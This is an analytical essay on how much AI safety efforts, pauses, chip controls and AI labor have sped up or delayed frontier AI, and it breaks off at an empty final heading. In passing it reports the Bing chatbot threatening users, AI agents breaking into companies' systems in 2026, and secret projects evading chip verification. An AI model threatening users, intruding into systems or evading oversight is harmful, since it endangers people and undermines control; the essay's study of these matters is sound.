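The best-known estimate of the speedup comes from a comment on a forum post, Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). Karnofsky argued that a careful AI company could be worth having because it could fund safety research and set an example, and that it would add little to the race if it never released anything more advanced than its rivals had. A reader who favored public campaigns against the AI companies disagreed. In mid-2023, this reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had sped AI up by three to five months over the previous nine months, mainly because it had probably led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

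The reader reasoned that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered models at that level, because Google was not yet a serious competitor, and that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed for longer after ChatGPT and again after GPT-4. The reader called the figure vague and cited nothing from inside OpenAI. Messages from the autumn of 2022 about why OpenAI chose its launch dates would be much better evidence.

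Even if the guess about the launches is right, only the release delays got shorter, because OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4. An earlier launch could have sped up only later models, by attracting money and competitors.

Karnofsky similarly objected that it was "a big leap" from releasing a product some months early to advanced AI arriving the same number of months early. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the companies already at the frontier had enough money to go at nearly full speed for the few months until GPT-4, which would have been just as impressive. The reader answered that the effects compound, because early excitement brings early investment, talent and demand for chips, so the total speedup could exceed the original three to five months. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought those things would have happened anyway, and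 moving them all forward by three months should move the result forward by about three months at most.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument, but he also had a large stake in it. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* discloses that his wife, Anthropic's president, owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He conceded that in mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration, and became less worried mainly because ChatGPT had already come out.

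Anthropic's absence might also have changed less than the guess implies. OpenAI was short of chips and could have bought some of those that Anthropic used. Anthropic's researchers would have worked elsewhere, perhaps at OpenAI. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that a slowdown at Anthropic would help its rivals recruit. If so, removing Anthropic would have relieved some of the pressure on OpenAI but also given it more resources.

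### Training on human feedback

ChatGPT was much easier to use than earlier language models, partly because of a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published an early version in 2017, using Atari games and a simulated robot. They wanted a way to teach AI goals that are easy to recognize but hard to write down.

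Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT came out. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures roughly agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

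He gave several reasons why the effect was small. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. ChatGPT shocked people mainly because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and they would have noticed by GPT-4 at the latest.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for more than a year and caused far less excitement. He pointed out that in that time the only other leading lab to build its own version of RLHF was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

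The two men turned out to mostly agree about the money. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano accepted that. But Christiano thought canceling the ChatGPT launch would have delayed advanced AI by only one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16. Habryka expected the extra money to go more directly into building advanced AI than most AI spending does, and he gave more weight to the chance that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. So they disagreed mostly about how much a given amount of investment speeds up advanced AI, and nobody has good data on that.

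Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, insulted and threatened users in February 2023, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. Others thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and one pointed out that earlier models trained without RLHF didn't have all the same faults. Sydney is weak evidence for Habryka's view, and only if the guess about its training is correct.

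Christiano also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested more suddenly when they realized what it could do. He expected this effect, a form of *compute overhang*, to cancel most of the time gained. He thought a better argument against his side was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models in the first place.

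### Warnings as advertising

Another critic says that warnings about superintelligent AI inspired software entrepreneurs to found OpenAI and other labs, by spreading the idea that it was possible and supremely powerful. In the critic's view, the people giving these warnings then made the same mistake with governments. The critic argues that a government that believes AI is the key to humanity's future will develop it for military purposes, as the US has done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt.

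The first half is fairly convincing for OpenAI, whose founders talked openly about the danger. It is less convincing for the investment boom after 2022. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, which gave investors enough reason to be interested without warnings about extinction. The 2023 pause letter came out after the boom had started and could have added to the excitement, but nobody has identified an investment that depended on it.

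The prediction about governments has partly come true. American officials came to treat AI as a contest with China, but their stated reasons for the chip controls didn't include the risk of losing control of AI. By late 2026 the government was taking a closer interest in the most capable models, but private companies were still building them.

Skeptics of the safety movement sometimes argue that it deserves little credit for public concern about AI, because popular culture had been full of dangerous machines since at least *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968. If so, it also deserves little blame for making AI look powerful.

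### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive. Four days later the company decided to rehire him, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Many people saw this as a failed attempt by safety advocates to slow OpenAI down. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *20th November 2023* that new reporting by Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported the theory of a clash between commercial speed and caution.

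The directors gave other reasons. Toner said in 2024 that all four people who fired Altman had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024). CBS News reported that in 2026, in testimony for Musk's lawsuit, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, that he told one person one thing and another the opposite.

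The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. OpenAI disclosed little else, as Fortune (2024) noted. The new board had an interest in this conclusion, and repeated it that May in response to criticism from former directors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). But the ousted directors had no reason to protect Altman, and their testimony also centers on trust.

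Safety still had something to do with Altman's firing. According to Toner, the conflict came to a head after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's, and Altman lied to other directors to try to push her out. McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), that people increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the commercial business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. These directors wanted a chief executive they could supervise, partly because AI might become dangerous, but that is different from wanting OpenAI to train its models more slowly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, also rejected the idea that the firing was about AI safety and thought Altman's conduct justified it.

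The crisis at OpenAI probably weakened oversight of the company, because the people who had challenged Altman left and he returned with more power. Anthropic reportedly had to reassure its investors that the same thing couldn't happen there. But any effect on the models is hard to find.

### Political backlash

The firing also helped people who already disliked the safety movement. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, had emerged in 2022 and 2023 largely in opposition to calls for caution. Campaign money followed in 2025, when investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation of AI.

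A backlash against safety efforts speeds AI up only if it removes restraints that would have existed without the safety movement. If it only defeats new rules, AI moves at the speed it would have had anyway. The end of Executive Order 14110 hardly counts as a speedup, because safety advocates had supported the order. The proposed ban on state AI laws might have counted if it had passed, because it could have blocked rules that states would have adopted for other reasons.

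The industry's money also achieved less than advocates had feared. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Transformer judged afterwards that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly while pro-safety groups had done well. It thought AI had decided few races, so the result doesn't show that voters had embraced AI safety. But it also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, which would be surprising if a backlash had ruined the chances of regulation.

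### Why the estimates are weak

The numerical guesses mostly concern companies and research from before the efforts of 2022 to 2025.

| Supposed cause | When it began | Claimed speed-up | Who made the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's existence | 2015 | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT | A critic of Anthropic |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | 2017 | A few days | Christiano |
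| Anthropic's existence | 2021 | 3 to 5 months | A critic replying to Karnofsky |
| The launch of ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1 to 4 weeks, or 8 to 16 weeks | Christiano; Habryka |

Adding these estimates together would count some of the speedup twice. The three to five months attributed to Anthropic come mainly from the early launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and ChatGPT also has its own row. Christiano made the point more generally to Habryka, arguing that if every important decision gets credit for a large share of the AI boom, the shares soon add up to many times the whole boom. Several causes can each look essential even when removing any one of them would have caused little delay, because the others would have filled the gap.

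All of these people were also writing after ChatGPT's huge success, which makes the steps that led to it look more important than they did at the time. Habryka is a partial exception because he says he had spent two years warning people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products, though he was partly relying on his memory of the conversations.

Most of the estimates also suit the people who made them. Christiano was judging his own work, and the critic who blamed OpenAI for speeding AI up by years said their own essay was not a balanced analysis. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, but gave few details and relied partly on information that wasn't public.

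Nobody can compare these guesses with a world in which OpenAI or Anthropic never existed. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because, as Karnofsky pointed out, a later ChatGPT would also have meant later attention from politicians. If regulation can be expected to slow AI, the earlier attention that ChatGPT brought was a benefit.

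## Counterfactual estimates: how much delay is plausible

Trend data can't reliably reveal a delay of six months or less, but simple arithmetic can set an upper limit. If the leading company alone had stopped training for six months, it could have delayed the frontier by up to six months in 2022 or 2023, but typically by only two or three months since then. The actual delay was probably far smaller, because before 2026 no leading company publicly stopped training for anything close to six months.

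### When the leader stops alone

Suppose the leading company stops for m months, the next developer is g months behind, and that developer carries on at its usual pace. Then:

frontier delay ≤ min(m, g)

Any part of the pause that outlasts the lead gains nothing, because the runner-up has taken over by then.

One way to estimate g is from how long each model led the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models led between GPT-4 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. For a six-month pause, GPT-4's lead gives a delay of min(6, 11.6), or six months. The median lead gives min(6, 1.6), or about seven weeks.

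Seven weeks is probably too low, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI held the record for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025, with several models each time. But those runs could overstate its lead, since a rival may have been close behind throughout.

A better estimate of g is how long another company took to match a record score. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, rivals had matched 16 of the records set after GPT-4's. The matches took between 16 days and seven months, with a median of about three months. On that basis, a typical leader that stopped for six months would have delayed the frontier by about three months.

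Small differences in score can change these figures a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it 12 weeks later. No rival passed o3 until November, so its lead is the seven-month maximum.

GPT-4's lead is uncertain too. Epoch's list has no score for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. If that model was as good as Google reported, the lead was about nine months, still long enough for a six-month pause to count fully as delay.

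### Why 2022 and 2023 mattered most

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and no other company's model outscored it on the index for a year and a half. No company since then could have delayed the frontier as much by holding back on its own.

That restraint would have worked best before GPT-4 existed. If OpenAI had started training GPT-4 six months later and everyone else had kept to the same dates, it would still have come out first, and a model that good would have arrived six months later.

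A pause after GPT-4's release, which the 2023 letter requested, would probably have gained less. As an illustration, if all of OpenAI's later releases had come six months later and other companies' releases had not moved, Claude 3 Opus would still have broken the record in February 2024. The delay would have been ten weeks for the score GPT-4 Turbo reached that April, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached in June. It would have been a little over four months for the score of the reasoning model o1-mini, which DeepSeek's R1 reached, and about three and a half months for o1's score, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached.

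This assumes that DeepSeek and Google would have built reasoning models just as soon without OpenAI's o1 to learn from, which is doubtful. If they had needed to see o1 first, a six-month pause at OpenAI could have delayed reasoning models by the full six months.

So g can vary. A three-month lead lasts six months if the rival has no new models to copy and slows to half its usual speed. It lasts only two months if the rival gains the leader's staff and customers and moves at one and a half times its usual speed. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

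When several companies stop together, g becomes their lead over the best developer that doesn't stop. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If all closed-model developers had stopped for six months that year and open-model developers had carried on as usual, the pause would have delayed the frontier by about four months.

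The formula also shows why some real delays did not slow the frontier. When Anthropic was preparing the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already been out for a month and scored four points higher. Even if the safeguards had delayed Opus 4 by several weeks, the record score would not have changed.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run in November 2026 is a better candidate for a delay that bought time. Globaia's chart based on Epoch's index shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead that month. If every rival was at least six weeks behind, the whole delay could count as time bought. But the index mostly covers models available outside the companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had much stronger ones in-house, so the true lead is unknown.

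### How much progress comes back after a pause

Developers may move faster after a pause than they would have otherwise, because chips and methods have piled up in the meantime. This is compute overhang. If they regain a share c of the lost progress, then:

net delay = m(1 − c)

If c is one half, a six-month pause by every developer causes a lasting delay of three months. If only the leader pauses, the formula uses min(m, g), the shorter of the pause and the leader's lead, instead of m. With a three-month lead and the same c, a six-month pause causes a lasting delay of six weeks.

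AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what happens when a developer resumes work after a pause. Progress could jump straight back to an underlying curve (c = 1), or it could continue from where it stopped at the old rate (c = 0). The post places the true value somewhere in between but gives no estimate. The value also determines how a pause affects a leading company that makes one, which would soon regain its lead if c is 1 but would lose that time for good if c is 0.

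A pause with a high c still delays the models that would have come out during it. But if developers had paused in 2023 and made up all the lost ground by 2025, the pause would not have delayed the more dangerous systems of 2026.

The main argument for a high c is that companies keep buying chips during a pause. The leading computing clusters were growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, so after six months a developer could restart with a cluster about 1.6 times as large. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that capabilities might then jump "almost overnight", and would jump further after a longer pause. It adds that people would expect this and might be afraid to end the pause. In that case the prospect of overhang would lengthen the delay.

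On the other side, developers learn from each large training run before they attempt a bigger one. AI Impacts gives the example of a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and user data that help build the next one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product, so a developer that missed a step in scale couldn't make it up quickly.

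A mathematical argument also supports a low c, though it depends on what the slowdown restricts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task an AI can do as a function of training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, which improve through experiments that also need compute. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research compute have both grown exponentially, and the model implies that if growth in compute halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

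To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. More compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both, though the gains seemed to level off slightly at the highest levels of compute. They don't consider the test decisive. They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, to project when AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month. The projected date is 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Developers wouldn't quickly make up that delay, because buying chips more slowly doesn't leave them with a stock of unused ones.

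But the same equations give nearly the opposite result for a pause in which companies keep buying chips, with most of the lost progress coming back within a year or two. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on all the computing that developers have ever used for experiments, and this total grows so fast that the latest months make up most of it. If it grows fourfold a year, missing six months of experiments would cut the total by half at the end of the pause, but by only an eighth a year later. Training compute could return to its trend immediately, since companies would already have the chips.

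The real recovery would be slower, because the model leaves out the time developers need to put new chips to use. The model also assumes that AI can't greatly speed up its own development without more chips. That assumption has looked weaker since AI began to speed up AI research in late 2025.

The pause letter asked companies to stop large training runs but not to stop buying chips or doing research, so c would probably have been high. The US export controls limited the chips themselves, which suggests a much lower c, but they applied to developers behind the frontier.

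### Whether other technologies caught up

If overhang were common, other technologies should show it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports no examples. A researcher there searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the trend.

The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress on the record in 1939, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Jet-powered cars began breaking records in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. However, few people spent much money on the record, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the field had been more valuable.

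Fiber-optic cables fit the shape of the graph better, but their progress paused because the next design needed three changes at once. AI's flat year after GPT-4 and its faster progress afterwards may also have a technical cause, because the speed-up came with a new kind of model.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a field they expect to stay restricted, and suppliers of key parts lose a customer. These are good reasons to expect a low c after a long government ban, but they apply much less to a voluntary six-month pause, during which investors would expect the work to resume and companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

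### Three hundred people against thirty thousand

In November 2022 a reader called Linch questioned whether there were enough safety advocates to slow AI down, in a comment on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), a post by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez. Linch had heard that there were maybe 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI. On a naive view, a person trying to slow AI would be 100 times less effective than one doing safety research, and would need to be exceptionally good at it to make up the difference.

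Another commenter, Max Clarke, thought the relevant numbers were smaller, with about 3,000 people at the frontier of AI and 30 at the frontier of alignment. He wrote that the odds weren't so bad if the other 270 alignment researchers could influence those 3,000, but stressed that this was a big "if".

A third, Emrik, replied that the 30,000 don't affect the comparison, because they are as much of a problem for someone doing safety research as for someone trying to slow them down. He argued that the value of extra time depends on how many people can use it. An average researcher among 300 does about 0.3 percent of the field's work, so one who switches to buying time makes up for the lost research by extending the time left by 0.3 percent. If ten years were left, that would be about 12 days.

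Emrik's break-even point sounds easy for one person to reach but gets harder when many people switch. Suppose that 60 of the 300 switched for three years and that everyone is equally productive. They would have given up 180 person-years of research. If the other 240 were the only people who could use the time gained, the 60 would have had to gain nine months to make up for the loss. If the field had grown to 1,000 people by then, a little over two months would have been enough.

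Linch replied to Emrik that AI companies might welcome a cheap safety technique, but that slowing down goes directly against their interests. The more people have a stake in AI, the harder it should be to persuade them to stop. Industry lobbied heavily before the veto of California's SB 1047, which partly supports this.

The ratio of 100 to one is a reason to expect resistance, but it can't be converted into months of delay, because influence depends on position as well as numbers. A few officials designed chip controls that affected every AI developer in China, one governor vetoed SB 1047, and the leaders of one company can postpone a training run. A small group in the right position might gain a lot of time, while a much larger one might gain none or, as Clarke warned, damage relations with AI researchers and make later cooperation harder.

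### What people have held back before

People have slowed other valuable technologies. Grace lists more than ten, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. Another of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

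Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has a longer list of about 160 technologies that countries may have held back, though he says that many of these cases need much more investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that countries delayed or abandoned a surprising number of technologies that had military or economic promise and that many people at the time considered inevitable. A technology can also fail because it is expensive or doesn't work very well, rather than because anyone held it back.

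In most of the best-documented cases, someone other than the developer could block the work. For instance, a regulator controlled the vaccine trials. In 1974, after researchers raised concerns about hazardous experiments, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year.

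The dangers were also easy to picture, and those who held back usually didn't expect a rival to gain much. Hardly any country pursues cloning humans or genetically altering babies, even without a formal agreement. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him.

Frontier AI mostly lacked these conditions from 2022 to 2025. No regulator could refuse a training run, the worst dangers were still hypothetical, and companies expected that waiting would benefit their competitors. Advanced chips were the main exception, because so few companies make them that the US government could put pressure on those companies. The danger became easier to picture in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training.

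These histories make restraint in AI look less far-fetched, but they don't show how likely it is to work, because they list technologies that people held back and leave out the failed attempts. They also don't include estimates of how many months each effort gained, which is the number needed here.

### The range for each mechanism

The limits for pauses in this table assume that rivals keep their usual pace and that nobody catches up afterwards.

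| Mechanism | Possible frontier delay | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains GPT-4 six months later | Up to 6 months | Good for the lead, but this never happened |
| The leader stops alone for six months, 2024 or later | Typically up to 3 months | Fair for the lead, weak for how rivals would react |
| All closed developers stop for six months, 2026 | Up to about 4 months | Fair for the gap, weak for how others would react |
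| Compute overhang after a pause | Cancels anything from none to all of the delay | Weak, with no clear example |
| Safety rules that add 1 to 2 percent to training costs | 3 to 6 days | Weak, a rough estimate |
| Holding back finished models | Unknown | Good for the release dates, none for the effect on later models |
| US chip controls | Unknown (for Chinese developers, up to about 7 months) | Good for the gap, weak for its cause |
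| Public campaigns and persuasion | Unknown | Very weak |
| Restraint like that in other technologies | Unknown | Fair that it happens, none for the number of months |
| Anthropic's existence | A speed-up of 3 to 5 months | Very weak, one commenter's guess |

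## What the record implies for using AI systems to gain time

In 2022, perhaps 300 people worked on alignment, compared with a guessed 30,000 trying to advance AI. AI labor could make up for that shortage, so some researchers want to use it to slow or coordinate AI development as well as to study alignment. Between 2022 and 2025, such labor would probably have helped most with checking whether companies had stopped. It would have done much less to make them want to stop, and their unwillingness explains more of what happened than the difficulty of checking does.

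### Three versions of the proposal

In *Have we already lost?*, Lawrence Chan describes the 2024 plan as gaining time through company promises and having AI systems do technical and policy work during that time. A less popular alternative was for a company to get so far ahead of its rivals that it could wait for many months. The main plan assumed that people couldn't solve the problem without help from AI, but could specify the technical problems well enough to hand them over, even if AI systems only worked well on tasks that are easy to check.

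Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives AI systems a larger role in *AI for AI safety*. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, people use AI to make AI safer, to judge how risky the next step is, and to hold development back when necessary. He wants the second loop to outpace or restrain the first. His examples include AI systems that negotiate deals, design commitments that rivals can check, and help develop monitoring equipment for chips.

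Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot" for slowing down, when AI systems can help enormously with safety but can't yet overpower humanity. If people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, they may do best to use it then, because AI systems can make use of the extra time. But he doubts that restraint used early leaves less for later. Early efforts might make later ones easier by giving people practice, and anyone who races toward dangerous systems while promising to slow down at the last moment invites skepticism.

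The most detailed version is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the US and China agree to track each other's chips and audit each other's data centers, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that the team gives it or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

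In both Chan's account and Plan A, AI systems mostly use time that people have gained in some other way. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, admits in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario. The US president proposes the deal because the writers decided he would. Carlsmith's list comes closer to a proposal for AI systems to gain the time themselves, but he doesn't expect this to be easy. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he calls political will the "first and most central bottleneck". He thinks restraint is probably harder to speed up with AI labor than alignment research is, because it depends on what people and institutions decide.

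### Evidence of danger

Five obstacles to slowing frontier AI came up repeatedly between 2022 and 2025. AI systems could have worked on all of them, but people would still have had to make a decision about each one.

| Obstacle | A task for AI systems | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear evidence of danger | Design and run tests of dangerous abilities | How much risk is too much |
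| No way to verify compliance | Write software that shows what a data center's chips are doing, and try to break it | Whether to let a rival's inspectors in |
| Rivals unwilling to stop | Search for terms that every side prefers to racing | Whether to sign |
| Missing legal authority | Draft laws and check companies' safety arguments | Whether to pass the laws and enforce them |
| Weak political will | Answer questions from officials and voters | Whether slowing AI is worth the cost |

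Anthropic's models passed its quick biology tests before good, harder tests existed, so the company could not show whether the models were safe or dangerous. More labor could have produced harder tests sooner, as well as more *model organisms*, which are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. But the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported needed people to do experiments, and they would have worked at about the same speed however many AI systems helped with the planning.

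AI systems probably couldn't have cleared up the ambiguity in 2024 or 2025, because they weren't good enough at the harder parts of the work. In November 2026 METR reported that it had asked much more capable models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and judging whether a test really shows danger takes similar skills.

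Better evidence eventually came from events. Chan argues in *Have we already lost?* that people are much more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones, and gives the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos as an example. Nobody could have demonstrated those abilities in 2023, because no model had them. Better evidence also wouldn't have settled how much risk to accept. Even if everybody had agreed that a model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a cautious company might have stopped while a less cautious one carried on.

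### Verification

The 2023 pause letter called for a verifiable pause but offered no method. AI labor could have helped a lot in developing one, because much of the work is engineering. Under Plan A, the two governments control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where auditors from the other country check the monitoring equipment. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that the technology would take one or two years to prepare. He had recently recommended grants to organizations working on it, so he has some stake in its success. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more.

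AI systems should be good at writing this kind of software and at looking for ways to cheat it, because anyone can test whether an attack works. They couldn't have sped up the manufacture and installation of the equipment nearly as much. Both governments would also have had to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing could take a little over two years to match a leader that had stopped. With 1.5 percent, the share that inspectors would miss by Plan A's estimate, the project would need about six halvings, or four years.

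The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It calculates that a hidden Chinese project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Reaching one is harder than matching a leader that stands still, because the supervised projects keep improving under Plan A. The plan also tries to slow research on algorithms. Carlsmith agrees that such research would probably slow during a pause, but points out that AI systems could speed it up again. He thinks a large coalition could be fairly confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power. To rule out secret research altogether, governments would need a level of surveillance that he finds "extremely scary in itself".

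Some of Plan A's readers wanted to stop researchers from sharing any new methods. A co-author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if the political will appeared. So even this stricter version depends on a decision that AI systems can't make for people.

### Rivals and laws

AI negotiators could help rivals who want to slow down but don't trust each other. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival races, the country has good reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and few countries would think victory was worth that. As in Katja Grace's toy game, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other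 to do, so a commitment that both can check might change the outcome.

The leading companies didn't want a deal in 2023, and a clever negotiator can't do much when the parties prefer to keep going. The biggest developers had already changed their minds about slowing down when they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, though they still had to work out terms.

AI systems might be more useful for cooperation between governments. An international body that approved new models would have to examine each country's technical secrets, and the US would expect China to have spies on the staff. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation might avoid this problem. For example, an AI system could inspect a model in a sealed data center and report only whether the model passed. Both countries would still have to trust the inspector and whoever built it.

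Officials rarely lacked legal authority because no one had drafted a law. California's SB 1047 was a finished bill when Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without a new AI law. Officials who want to act quickly may already have legal powers they have not used.

AI labor could do more once a law exists. Carlsmith wants companies to submit a *safety case*, a detailed argument that a system is safe, to a neutral third party before each dangerous step. A small agency could use AI to check hundreds of pages of technical claims that its staff would not have time to read. Using AI this way could cause delay, but it could also reduce it, because a faster agency would approve safe models sooner.

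### AI persuasion and political will

AI systems might seem best placed to remove the remaining obstacle, because they have become very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

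In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

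AI's advantage over human debaters comes mostly from volume. In the first experiment, AI systems wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Volume helps a campaign that can get people to read a lot of text, but the result is little evidence of how AI would affect a private meeting with a minister.

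The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the shift from AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any shift from the human persuaders. A lasting change of two points could decide a close vote, but it would do little to sustain a treaty through several governments.

Changing public opinion probably wouldn't have slowed frontier AI between 2022 and 2025. In one 2023 poll, two-thirds of Americans already wanted some kind of pause, and Chan notes that the public broadly supported SB 1047. He adds that people worried mainly about AI's electricity use and its effect on jobs, so a campaign about catastrophic risk might have deepened their support. But Newsom could veto the bill despite that support, and companies could keep training models whatever the polls showed.

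For some of its later reforms, Plan A relies on a gentler kind of influence. It envisions AI forecasters so reliable that voters, politicians and journalists use them to compare policies. Such forecasts might sway officials who are uncertain about the danger, but they would have less effect on officials who accept them and still care more about beating China or attracting investment.

### Whether using AI this way is legitimate

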